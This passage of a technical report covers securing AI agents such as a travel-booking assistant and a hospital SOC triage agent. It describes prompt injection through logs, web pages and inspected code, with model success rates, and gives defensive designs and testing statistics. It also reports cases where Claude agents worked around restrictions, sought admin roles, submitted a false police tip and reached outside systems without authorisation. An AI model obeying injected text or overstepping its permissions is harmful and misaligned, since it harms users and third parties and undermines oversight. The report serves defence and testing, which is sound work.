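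A second agent doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained the wrong machine. Another agent had identified the right one and objected, but the lead only told it to record the disagreement. An agent that checks others therefore needs the power to stop an action and send it to a person.

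### What newer models do

Some newer models resist attacks in logs much better than GPT-4o-mini, which came out in 2024. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate and fix faults in cloud systems. Each model faced each of 32 attacks five times. Shah's program intercepted every command, so none of them ran.

| Model | Tried to run the attacker's exact command | Tried to run any dangerous command |
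|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% |

The other three models ran the attacker's exact command at rates between those of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 never ran it, but in nearly a fifth of the runs it came up with a dangerous command of its own. It never did this in 50 runs with harmless logs, so the hostile text was influencing it.

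Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same text without the surrounding log entry. Instructing the models to investigate without fixing anything helped more. Seven models then tried the attacker's command in under 2 per cent of runs, but Llama still tried it in 30 per cent. Removing the tools that make changes would have protected every model.

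A score of zero in one test is weak evidence of how a model will handle a different attack or perform in a different harness. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Tenet demonstrated attacks through the error logs of three widely used services. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, one attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that scored zero in Shah's test. In another demonstration, hostile text in a firewall log led the coding agent Cursor to change the company's internet address records, which would have let the attacker reroute the company's web and email traffic.

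The attack worked because one agent could both read the firewall's logs and rewrite the address records. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a similar, potentially vulnerable setup. In another demonstration, one agent read the hostile log and passed the attacker's suggested fix to a second agent as its own finding, and the second agent applied it. Labels that mark text as untrusted therefore have to stay attached when one agent reports to another.

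### Friendly Fire and agents that inspect code

Security teams also ask agents whether outside code is safe to use. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack called Friendly Fire that uses this check to compromise the machine running it. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov added files to a copy of a real open-source library, then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. The agents ran the attacker's program on the machine they were running on.

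The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although Khlaaf and Milanov had designed it only for Sonnet 4.6. They report repeated successes but no success rate. In some runs the model detected a problem with the files but ran the program anyway.

The agents' design made this possible by letting them run programs that came with the code they were inspecting, and by having a second model approve the commands instead of a person. Running a security checker looks like a normal part of a security test, so the second model was unlikely to block it.

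An agent can inspect most code without running it. If a test requires running the code, the agent should use a disposable machine with no credentials and no connection to the company's network. Khlaaf and Milanov warn that attackers may escape from such environments, so nothing valuable should be within reach of the machine.

### How much AI triage helps analysts

The best evidence from outside the security industry is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes 14 months in a university SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an assistant called the Companion. It looks up evidence in the systems analysts normally search and drafts a report. All its tools are read-only, so a failed run wastes an investigation but doesn't alter any systems.

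Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They used at least part of its text in 91 per cent of their reports and agreed with its verdict in 67 per cent. Three analysts handled 100 of the alerts. One took a median of 9.9 minutes per alert, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and another took 7.6 minutes, compared with 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, which shows no clear saving. The researchers estimate from the timings and the analysts' impressions that the Companion saved these three 30 to 50 per cent of their time.

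The true figure could well be lower, because the analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion, the times for doing the work by hand are from memory, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

The Companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule, which reacted to a type of connection that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew that students did this, but the Companion didn't have that information.

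In seven cases the Companion labelled an alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but an intruder would want the Companion to label an attack benign, and the study can't show whether analysts would catch that error.

Microsoft's evidence has the same gap. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the company's own agent for sorting suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate than those of a control group. They did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, but the paper's summary of the results does not include the same finding for benign ones.

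In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1 per cent of 475 real incidents and dismissed 73.4 per cent of 319 false alarms. Human analysts typically recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real incidents and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms, but those ranges come from general experience in SOCs, not from the same cases.

The AI Now Institute draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from Friendly Fire and advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence at all. Its objection is strong for agents that can run any command or reach critical systems, but less convincing for an assistant like the Companion, which can only read. A misleading report from such an assistant is still dangerous, but analysts can use some of the time the assistant saves them to check the report against the evidence.

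### A design that expects the agent to be fooled

The following design keeps most of that benefit:

1. Ordinary code extracts fixed fields from each record, such as the time, the device identifier, the destination and whether a login succeeded. Each value keeps a label naming the system that recorded it.
2. A reading model without tools receives the free text and answers set questions about it, as in the dual-model pattern. For example, "Does this command download another program?" allows only yes, no or unclear.
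3. An investigating agent decides what to look up next, using read-only tools.
4. The agent proposes to close the alert or take a response action by filling in a form.
5. Ordinary code checks the form against records the intruder can't easily write. It then carries out the action, asks an analyst or refuses.

Pasquini and colleagues' defence for repair agents goes further than the second step by removing most text that outsiders could have written. It blocked their attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. A SOC can't remove text so freely because the intruder's command line may be the best evidence it has. If the investigating agent needs the original text to follow a lead, the program can supply it, since the last step doesn't depend on the agent being right.

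Read-only tools need limits too. In one of Nakajima's demonstrations, the agent sent sensitive data to an attacker through a tool meant for enriching records. Outside lookups should therefore go only to a fixed list of services and contain only items such as file fingerprints and outside addresses. Giving the agent an investigator's permissions instead of an administrator's would have blocked that attack and others that ran commands, but it would not have stopped the agent from hiding evidence or flagging a harmless program as malicious.

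#### Closing an alert

The agent should never close an alert based on free text alone. Two records from different systems have to support a harmless explanation, and the intruder must not be able to write either of them.

This rule suits the student connections in the university SOC. The program could close an alert about one of these connections when the device register lists the machine as a student's own and the firewall shows that little data has left it. Some intrusions will also meet both conditions, so the program should reopen the alert if another one names the same device within a week.

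When an analyst makes the decision, the agent's report should include the evidence as well as a summary. Analysts hardly used the Companion until it attached screenshots of each lookup. The model could write only text, so it could not have made up a screenshot. If the summary leaves out an attack, the analyst can still see it in the attached records.

#### Checking a response action

Every value in a response action should come from a trusted field. Nguyen tested a set of defences that included this rule on eight scenarios. Three led to a harmful action without the defences and none did with them, though the test was small and covered only one model on one system. The rule would also have stopped the change to address records in Tenet's demonstration, because the new values came from a log.

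Addington's system, Agent-Lock, requires a form listing the action, its target, the supporting records and a way to reverse it. Ordinary code then checks the form against the company's inventory and rules. Addington tested it on 50 synthetic incidents, 15 of which contained hostile text or false evidence against the company's own machines. The unprotected agent took a harmful action in 22 per cent of the runs on those 15. Requiring the form without checking it reduced this to 18 per cent, and checking it reduced it to zero. Successful responses to real threats fell from 98 to 94 per cent.

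The form did little on its own because a deceived agent can fill it in convincingly. The program has to fetch the supporting records itself and ignore the agent's description of them.

Agent-Lock also keeps a list of protected machines, such as the servers that handle logins, and blocks any attempt to isolate or shut them down, whatever the evidence. It treats a machine missing from the inventory as protected, which prevents accidental outages. But an intruder's own device will also be missing from the inventory, so the program should alert an analyst to unknown machines immediately.

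Limiting how often the agent can act reduces the damage from a repeated mistake. Agent-Lock escalates to a person after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. When the agent reaches the limit, control should pass to an analyst. If all responses simply stopped, an intruder could use up the limit with false alarms before the real attack.

Containment should expire automatically. If the program isolates a laptop for only 30 minutes, a mistaken isolation ends even if nobody notices it. An intruder could wait out the 30 minutes, so the program has to page an analyst when the isolation begins, and the analyst can extend it.

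| Action | Rule | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and look up addresses | Run | Read-only account, fixed list of services |
| Close an alert | Run if two independent records support it, otherwise ask | Reopens after a related alert |
| Block an outside address | Run if two independent records support it, otherwise ask | 1 hour; never the gateway or a service the hospital needs |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Run if two independent records support it, otherwise ask | 30 minutes; three laptops an hour, then ask |
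| Isolate an ordinary server | Ask | 30 minutes unless the analyst extends it |
| Isolate a protected machine | Never | An analyst can do it with separate tools |
| Delete logs or change detection rules | Never | None |

Under the general rule for confirmations, the agent would ask before isolating a laptop, because the employee loses working time. An exception is justified here because an intruder may spread while the agent waits, as long as other evidence corroborates the threat and the isolation expires after a short time.

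#### What the analyst confirms

An analyst at three in the morning needs to see what will stop working and which evidence the intruder could have written. For a server that handles printing, the request might be:

```
Isolate printing server PR-02 for 30 minutes
Will stop: printing on four wards
Firewall: 41 connections to a known malicious address since 02:31
Inventory: no maintenance planned tonight
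Server's own report (could be false): new program started at 02:30
To undo: press Reconnect, takes about 1 minute
[Isolate]   [Block that address only]   [Leave connected]
```

A travel assistant can treat an unanswered approval request as a refusal. In a SOC, the program should page a second analyst after a few minutes without an answer and meanwhile take any smaller action its rules allow. Approval fatigue is a risk here too, so the agent should not ask about actions that the rules already allow or forbid.

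### Waiting for a person or isolating at once

Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised, *W* the cost of isolating it wrongly, and *D* the extra damage an intruder would do, on average, while the agent waits for an analyst. Isolating at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W* from mistakes, and waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Isolating at once is therefore better when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

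The euro amounts below are assumptions, and a hospital would replace them with its own. They are based on an analyst taking 20 minutes to respond and deciding correctly, and on an intruder having a 10 per cent chance of spreading in that time. Spreading costs €50,000 if it starts from the laptop and €500,000 if it starts from the server that holds patient records.

| | Finance laptop | Patient-records server |
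|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong isolation (*W*) | €100 | €200,000 |
| Expected damage from waiting (*D*) | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Isolate at once if *p* is above | 2% | 80% |

The agent's verdict alone gives a low *p*. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real. At the rates in *SIR-Bench*, the agent would flag 9.7 of the real alerts and about 263 of the 990 false ones, so *p* would be 3.6 per cent. That is just above the threshold for isolating a laptop, but the hospital would isolate about 27 healthy laptops for every compromised one. The agent would soon reach its limit of three isolations an hour, and the remaining flagged alerts would go to analysts.

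Now suppose the program also requires a matching firewall record, which exists for 90 per cent of the real intrusions but only 1 per cent of the false alarms. About 8.7 real intrusions and 2.6 false alarms remain, and *p* rises to 77 per cent. The program can now isolate a laptop with reasonable confidence, but *p* is still below the threshold for isolating the server.

Even a much higher *p* should not change the decision about the server. The calculation assumes the evidence is genuine, but an intruder who wants the server offline will try to make it look compromised when an outage would do the most harm. The server therefore belongs on the protected list, and only an analyst can isolate it.

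In the meantime, the hospital can partly protect the server by blocking its connection to the one suspicious address. This might cost €2,000 if the suspicion is wrong, and prevent €25,000 of damage, half the expected total, if it is right. Blocking is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds 2,000 / (2,000 + 25,000), or about 7 per cent. Since the probability here is 77 per cent, the program should block the address at once and page an analyst to decide about the server.

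## Testing the agent before release and limiting the damage afterwards

The hospital's rule for isolating laptops depends on how often the agent is right, which the hospital can learn only by testing it. The hospital should test the whole agent, with the permissions and checks it will have in use, because the AgentTrap experiments showed that a model's result in one program doesn't carry over to another.

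### How to design the test

The tester writes each harmful outcome from the threat map as a condition that ordinary code can check, such as "the mock bank records a payment to a hotel the user didn't pick". The code should look at what the tools did and ignore what the agent reports. To detect leaks, the tester can give the agent a fake passport number that appears nowhere else, then search for that number in everything the agent sends out.

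Next, the tester places hostile text in each source the agent reads, one source at a time, so that a failure points to the path that caused it. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents a method from a study of 14 models that isolates variables in this way and also adapts its attacks. For the trip to Lisbon, the plan might include these cases:

| Where the tester puts the problem | Harmful outcome | How code detects it |
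|---|---|---|
| Hotel description | The agent pays for a different room, or more than €540 | Compare the mock bank's records with the user's request |
| Calendar invitation | A stranger learns about another appointment | Search outgoing requests for a code word planted in that appointment |
| Note the agent saved on an earlier trip | The agent books the attacker's hotel on the next trip | Compare the booking with the new request, in a new session |
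| Result from the search sub-agent | The booking sub-agent takes a step outside the plan | Compare its tool calls with the plan |
| No hostile text, but the website refuses the booking | The agent works around the refusal | Look for any action outside its permissions |

Testers are likely to miss malicious text that an agent saves in one session and acts on in a later one. Chu reviewed 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) and found no benchmark for attacks that persist between sessions. One attack in the survey used only ordinary queries and got false records into an agent's memory in 98.2 per cent of attempts. Chu sorted the papers alone, and a newer benchmark may exist because the search ended in April 2026. A company can test for this weakness itself by planting the text in one session and checking what the agent does in the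 next.

The tester has to be able to change a failed attack and try again, as a real attacker would. The tester should know how the defences work, see why each attempt failed, and have a fixed limit, such as a week or 5,000 attempts. The results should state that limit, because zero successes after one try per source is much weaker evidence of security than zero after a week of revisions.

The tester should also keep some attacks secret from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the examples they have seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this in a two-week test with Anthropic of Claude Code's automated review. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set that had got past the review. Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried a second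 set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

A fix can reintroduce an old vulnerability, so the tester should rerun every earlier attack after each change. The 7 per cent miss rate applies only to attacks Apollo built to find the reviewer's weak points, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

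Finally, the tester measures the agent's usefulness by the share of ordinary tasks it completes, with and without hostile text present. Some benchmarks combine safety and usefulness in one score. On one of these, BeSafe-Bench, none of the 13 agents tested completed even 40 per cent of the tasks while respecting all the safety constraints, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026). Refusals and reckless actions both lower such a score, so it is hard to game, but a designer needs separate figures to know which to fix.

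### AgentDojo and what came after it

AgentDojo, which appeared in 2024, made it routine to test agents this way. Each attack case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and puts hostile text in something the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, but it no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence. The attacks are fixed and public, so a developer can tune a model against them, even unintentionally. The 949 test cases also overlap heavily because they all reuse the same 97 ordinary tasks.

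No single benchmark has replaced it. Researchers have built adaptive versions, such as AutoDojo, and companies increasingly hire outside testers who keep their scenarios private. Private scenarios are harder to train against, but outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the test.

Some published figures look like attack success rates but measure something else. According to the headline of the Tech Times article, only 11 per cent of AI agents "survive a single hostile document". The assessment the article describes, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do and what defences they had. The 11 per cent were the agents with both high exposure and strong defences. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone attacked the agents. An agent that attackers had very few ways to reach would have fallen outside the 11 per cent,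 however safe it was.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic commissioned one of the more informative recent tests from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. The testers used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. They tried 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each 10 times per model. They counted an attack as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to irreversible and possibly harmful actions, such as financial fraud or sending out private data.

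| Model | Attack success with automated review | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these rates correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts without review and 42 with it. OpenAI's review mode therefore cut successful attacks by roughly two thirds, though the two figures come from separate runs.

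If the 0.09 per cent figure for the Claude models covers the same three models, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. A fall from 2 successes to none could easily be chance, so the test provides almost no evidence about what the automated review adds. It is good evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks.

The testers tuned their attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not on the agents in the table. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often. Tuning on Opus 4.7 doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, because attacks tuned on one Claude model should, if anything, work better on other Claude models.

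GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots. Both agents used a browser connection written by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions, so customers may be better protected than these rates suggest. Anthropic published the results in an article promoting its own review mode, shortly after OpenAI released a new version of OpenAI's review mode.

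### What zero successes can prove

Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 720 attempts, *p* is 0.42 per cent, so one Claude model's perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 240.

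But the 720 attempts were not independent, because they were 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times. A model that detects a trick once will probably detect it every time. In the extreme case, where each scenario either always works or never works, the repeats add no information and *n* is effectively 72. The upper limit is then 4.1 per cent, ten times as high.

The truth lies somewhere between. With *k* scenarios, *m* tries of each and a correlation ρ between tries of the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is

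*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the upper limit is 2.3 per cent. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which no attempt succeeded, so a careful reader should use the 4.1 per cent limit. A company that wants a stronger result should add more scenarios before it adds more repeats.

All these limits assume the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. An attacker can choose a kind of attack that nobody included, and the calculation can't put a limit on its success.

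#### Small rates and many attempts

Even at a success rate of 0.09 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰). At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 5.83 per cent, that chance passes 50 per cent after 12 attempts.

The number of attempts depends mostly on the attacker. Suppose a travel company handles 100,000 trips a month and its assistant reads 50 pages for each. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, the assistant would encounter an injection on about 40 of those trips, and most would be harmless pranks. If 0.09 per cent of injections succeeded, the company would expect one success in just over two years. But if an attacker got hostile text onto a popular hotel's page and 10,000 assistants read it, the attacker could expect nine successes at the same rate. With the Lisbon limit of €540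 on each hotel payment, the travellers could lose at most €4,860 in total. Without a limit, nine travellers' credit cards would be at risk, so the value of a low success rate depends on what the assistant is permitted to do.

An average can also hide one attack that works much better than the rest. If both successes against the unprotected Claude models came from the same scenario, that scenario worked in 2 of its 30 tries, or 6.7 per cent. An attacker would drop the other 71 scenarios and use that one. Test results should therefore include the success rate of the best attack as well as the average.

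### What detection filters add

Filters that look for hostile text can raise far more false alarms than real ones, because almost everything they check is harmless. In a million pages with eight injections, a hypothetical filter that catches 99 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary pages would usually catch all eight, but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one ordinary page in 126,000.

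A laboratory test in which half the pages are hostile won't reveal this problem. The tester should also run the filter on a large sample of ordinary pages and count how many bookings it would interrupt.

With so many false alarms, the response to an alarm has to cause little disruption. In Claude Code's automated mode, a filter checks web pages, files and tool outputs, and adds a warning to the model's input when something looks like an injection. A false warning does little harm, whereas blocking the page could ruin a legitimate search. The model may ignore the warning, so the automated reviewer also checks the actions the model then proposes.

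The tester has to attack the complete system and measure the combined success rate, because multiplying the two layers' error rates can understate the risk. If a filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and the model obeys 1 per cent, multiplying gives a success rate of 0.1 per cent. That figure holds only if the two fail independently, and an adaptive attacker will search for text that gets past both.

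A travel company can use filters to stop some attacks from reaching the model and to learn that someone is targeting it, but it still needs payment limits.

### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes failures in which nobody had planted any hostile text. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
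- submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- reached data that its owner had put behind a fee or an access token;
- evaded limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

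Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-documented case. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the form, indicating that it might know something about one of the cases. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

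The design allowed this by letting the agent submit forms on websites that belonged to people outside the experiment. A travel company could make the same mistake by testing its assistant on real booking sites, where the assistant might reserve rooms nobody wants. The company should test on copies of the websites with fake money, and ordinary code should block every connection to the real ones.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, instead of stopping. Similar incidents happened inside the company during ordinary work. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, a request for read-only access to billing data led it to try to get a role with full administrative control. The automated review stopped both attempts.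 OpenAI has had comparable problems, and in September it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to Fortune.

Tests that only plant hostile text would miss all of this, so some test cases should put an obstacle in the agent's way, such as a sold-out hotel or a page that requires payment, and check whether it stops. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic admits its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents.

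#### Seven months to find an incident

A more serious set of failures went unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

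Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what the model read and did. The search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious. A meaningful failure rate would count only the runs in which the failure was possible. Most of the 481 million runs probably had no way to reach an outside system, so including them all would make the failure seem rarer than it is.

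The fault was also much easier to detect than the model's behaviour. A firewall alarm on any outside connection from the supposedly closed environment would have exposed it on the first day, without anyone reading a transcript.

### Releasing in stages

Because tests miss things, a company should give a new agent little power at first and add more as evidence accumulates. A travel company might use these stages:

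| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Book on copies of websites with fake money | No payment outside the limits after a week of adaptive attacks |
| Shadow trial | Read real pages and propose bookings, which staff make themselves | Staff accept nearly all of 300 proposals and find none harmful |
| Staff trips | Pay up to €200 for rooms with free cancellation | 300 bookings without a harmful action |
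| 1 per cent of customers | Pay within normal limits, with every payment confirmed | 3,000 bookings without a harmful action |
| All customers | The same | Continuous monitoring |

Under the 3/*n* rule, the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use is probably below 1 per cent after 300 bookings without one, and below 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The company should set these conditions in advance, or it may settle for whatever testing it has finished by the launch date.

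Staged release is good for finding overreach and misunderstandings, but it includes too few attacks to measure how well the agent resists them. If one booking in 2,500 encounters a prompt injection, 3,000 bookings will include only about one, so developers need the adaptive tests to measure resistance.

The SOC agent suits a shadow trial particularly well. For a few months, it can recommend which laptops to isolate while analysts make the decisions, and the hospital can compare its recommendations with theirs. Analysts should also recheck a random sample of the alerts that the agent recommended closing.

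Anthropic also released its automated review in steps. On 14 August it made the feature the default for individual and team subscribers, but kept it optional for business customers to give their administrators time to review the change. In late October it extended the default to most of its other apps.

Each test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. After a change of model, tools or permissions, the company should repeat the closed test and return to an earlier stage. It should release the update to a small share of customers first and keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back.

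### Logs the agent cannot alter

Anthropic found the January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence.

The surrounding program should write the log and send each entry at once to a separate machine. The agent's account should have no access to that machine, and the program should be able to add entries but never change or delete them. Each entry needs:

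- the user's request and any confirmation;
- what the agent read, and where it came from;
- the tool call that the model proposed, and whether the program allowed it;
- what the tool actually did;
- the versions of the model, the program and the permission rules.

The program can link the log entries in a chain to make tampering visible. It calculates a short code for entry *i* as *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous code and *H* is a cryptographic hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later code. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should store the latest code somewhere else every few minutes.

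A log like this contains travel plans and private messages. The program should replace passport and card numbers with placeholders, and only a few investigators should be able to read the rest.

Nobody can read the whole log, so rules that need little computing power should first select entries for closer review, as in Anthropic's second search. The travel company could search the log every hour for payments without a matching confirmation and for data sent to unfamiliar addresses. It should also compare the log with the bank's and the hotels' records, which would reveal any booking missing from the log.

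A company should also check a sample of the actions that its automated review refuses, to see whether they were harmful. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code's automated review, about 10 per cent of sessions had at least one refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the review works, but the figure doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones that the reviewer misjudged. A sudden rise in refusals may mean that someone is attacking the agent.

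### Stopping the agent

The program surrounding the agent has to enforce a stop, as it does any other limit. It revokes the grants of the agent and its sub-agents and cancels their waiting actions. The user needs a button for this on their phone, which Summer Yue did not have when OpenClaw was deleting her email. The company needs a button that stops every customer's agent, in case an attack spreads.

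Some safeguards should stop an agent automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's test environments for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Claude Code's automated review is more lenient. The model may look for another route after a refusal, and a person takes over only after repeated refusals. This lets long coding tasks continue, but many of the October failures came from this kind of persistence. For payments and disclosures, a travel assistant should end the task after one refusal and ask the user what to do. The program should also block other routes to the same result.

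The program also has to decide what state to leave things in when it stops. If it stops after booking the flight but before booking the hotel, it should tell the user what the agent has paid for and when any free cancellation ends. A SOC agent that stops during an intrusion should leave existing isolations in place, extend their time limits and hand control to an analyst.

### Undoing and reporting

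When the program carries out an action, it should store the details needed to undo it, such as the booking reference and the cancellation deadline. The company should practise undoing actions with these details, because an untested cancellation process may fail when 500 bookings need reversing.

Noticing a mistake quickly matters as much as being able to undo it. A company that compares its records every night can usually cancel a wrong booking before the free-cancellation deadline. If the company takes 81 days to notice the mistake, as long as it took the Philadelphia police to hear of the false tip, the trip will probably be over.

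After a leak of personal data, the company can only stop further disclosures, replace any exposed passwords or keys, and warn the people affected in time for them to protect themselves.

The people affected may not be customers. Anthropic's incidents affected website owners who had never chosen to deal with Claude, and the company notified each government agency and briefed the White House. Regardless of any legal duty to report, a travel company should know in advance whom to contact at its hotels, airlines and payment companies. It should tell them what the agent did and when, what data it touched and what they should check.

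Recipients could often find the problem sooner if agents identified themselves. The false tip was in the Philadelphia website's records from July, but the police had no reason to look for it. If an agent adds its operator's name and a contact address to every form it submits, a hotel that receives a strange booking can report it to the operator the same day.

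## Checking the design against official guidance and law

Governments now ask software makers to follow much of the design described so far. Most of this is advice, but part of it has been a legal duty in the European Union since September 2026.

### Where the demand for secure design comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege and denying access by default as design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. "Secure by design" became a policy demand much later. In April 2023, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which objected that customers were carrying most of the burden of security, for example by changing default passwords and working through long "hardening guides".

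The agencies wanted makers to take responsibility for what happens to their customers. They said a product should arrive with its protections switched on, at no extra charge. The maker would publish a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of switching a protection off, instead of a hardening guide. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge along these lines.

The EU went further and made this a legal requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to develop hardware and software on secure-by-design principles, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

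### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its four partner countries published on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks into five kinds. The last column gives examples of these risks for the two agents in this report.

| Kind of risk | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
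| Privilege | Access wider than the task needs, stolen agent credentials | One stolen key opens every traveller's bookings |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permission checks that run only at start-up | A permission checked on Monday still allows a payment on Friday |
| Behaviour | Shortcuts nobody intended, deception, manipulation by attackers | A SOC agent told to reduce the backlog closes alerts without investigating |
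| Structural | Errors that spread between connected agents and tools | The search agent invents a fare and the booking agent relies on it |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace to a cause | The logs don't show which sub-agent chose the wrong date |

Several recommendations match the design in earlier sections. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Agents can't change their own privileges or write to their logs, and a person reviews any request to delete audit records. The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

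Two other recommendations are weaker because they depend on models that hostile text can mislead. The agencies want models to consider how trustworthy a source is when making decisions, and they suggest having redundant agents check each other's output. The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations, illustrated with invented scenarios, but no test results that would help a small company decide which to adopt first.

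### Can these agents count as low-risk?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They set no threshold for "low-risk", but they ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

Read literally, the advice rules out a travel assistant that makes payments, because the assistant handles passport data and money. Capping each loss at €540 does not make the task low-risk, because thousands of assistants can read the same malicious hotel page.

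The guidance can be read as allowing the assistant. The agencies also say that agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval, which suggests that agents may have some part in such actions. In the Lisbon design, the model compares hotels, which is close to a low-risk task, while ordinary code holds the passport number and charges only what the user has approved.

That argument is persuasive for purchases the user confirms, but much weaker for those made while the user is away, because nobody approves the final basket. A company that offers such purchases should admit that it is departing from the advice, and start with small amounts and refundable bookings.

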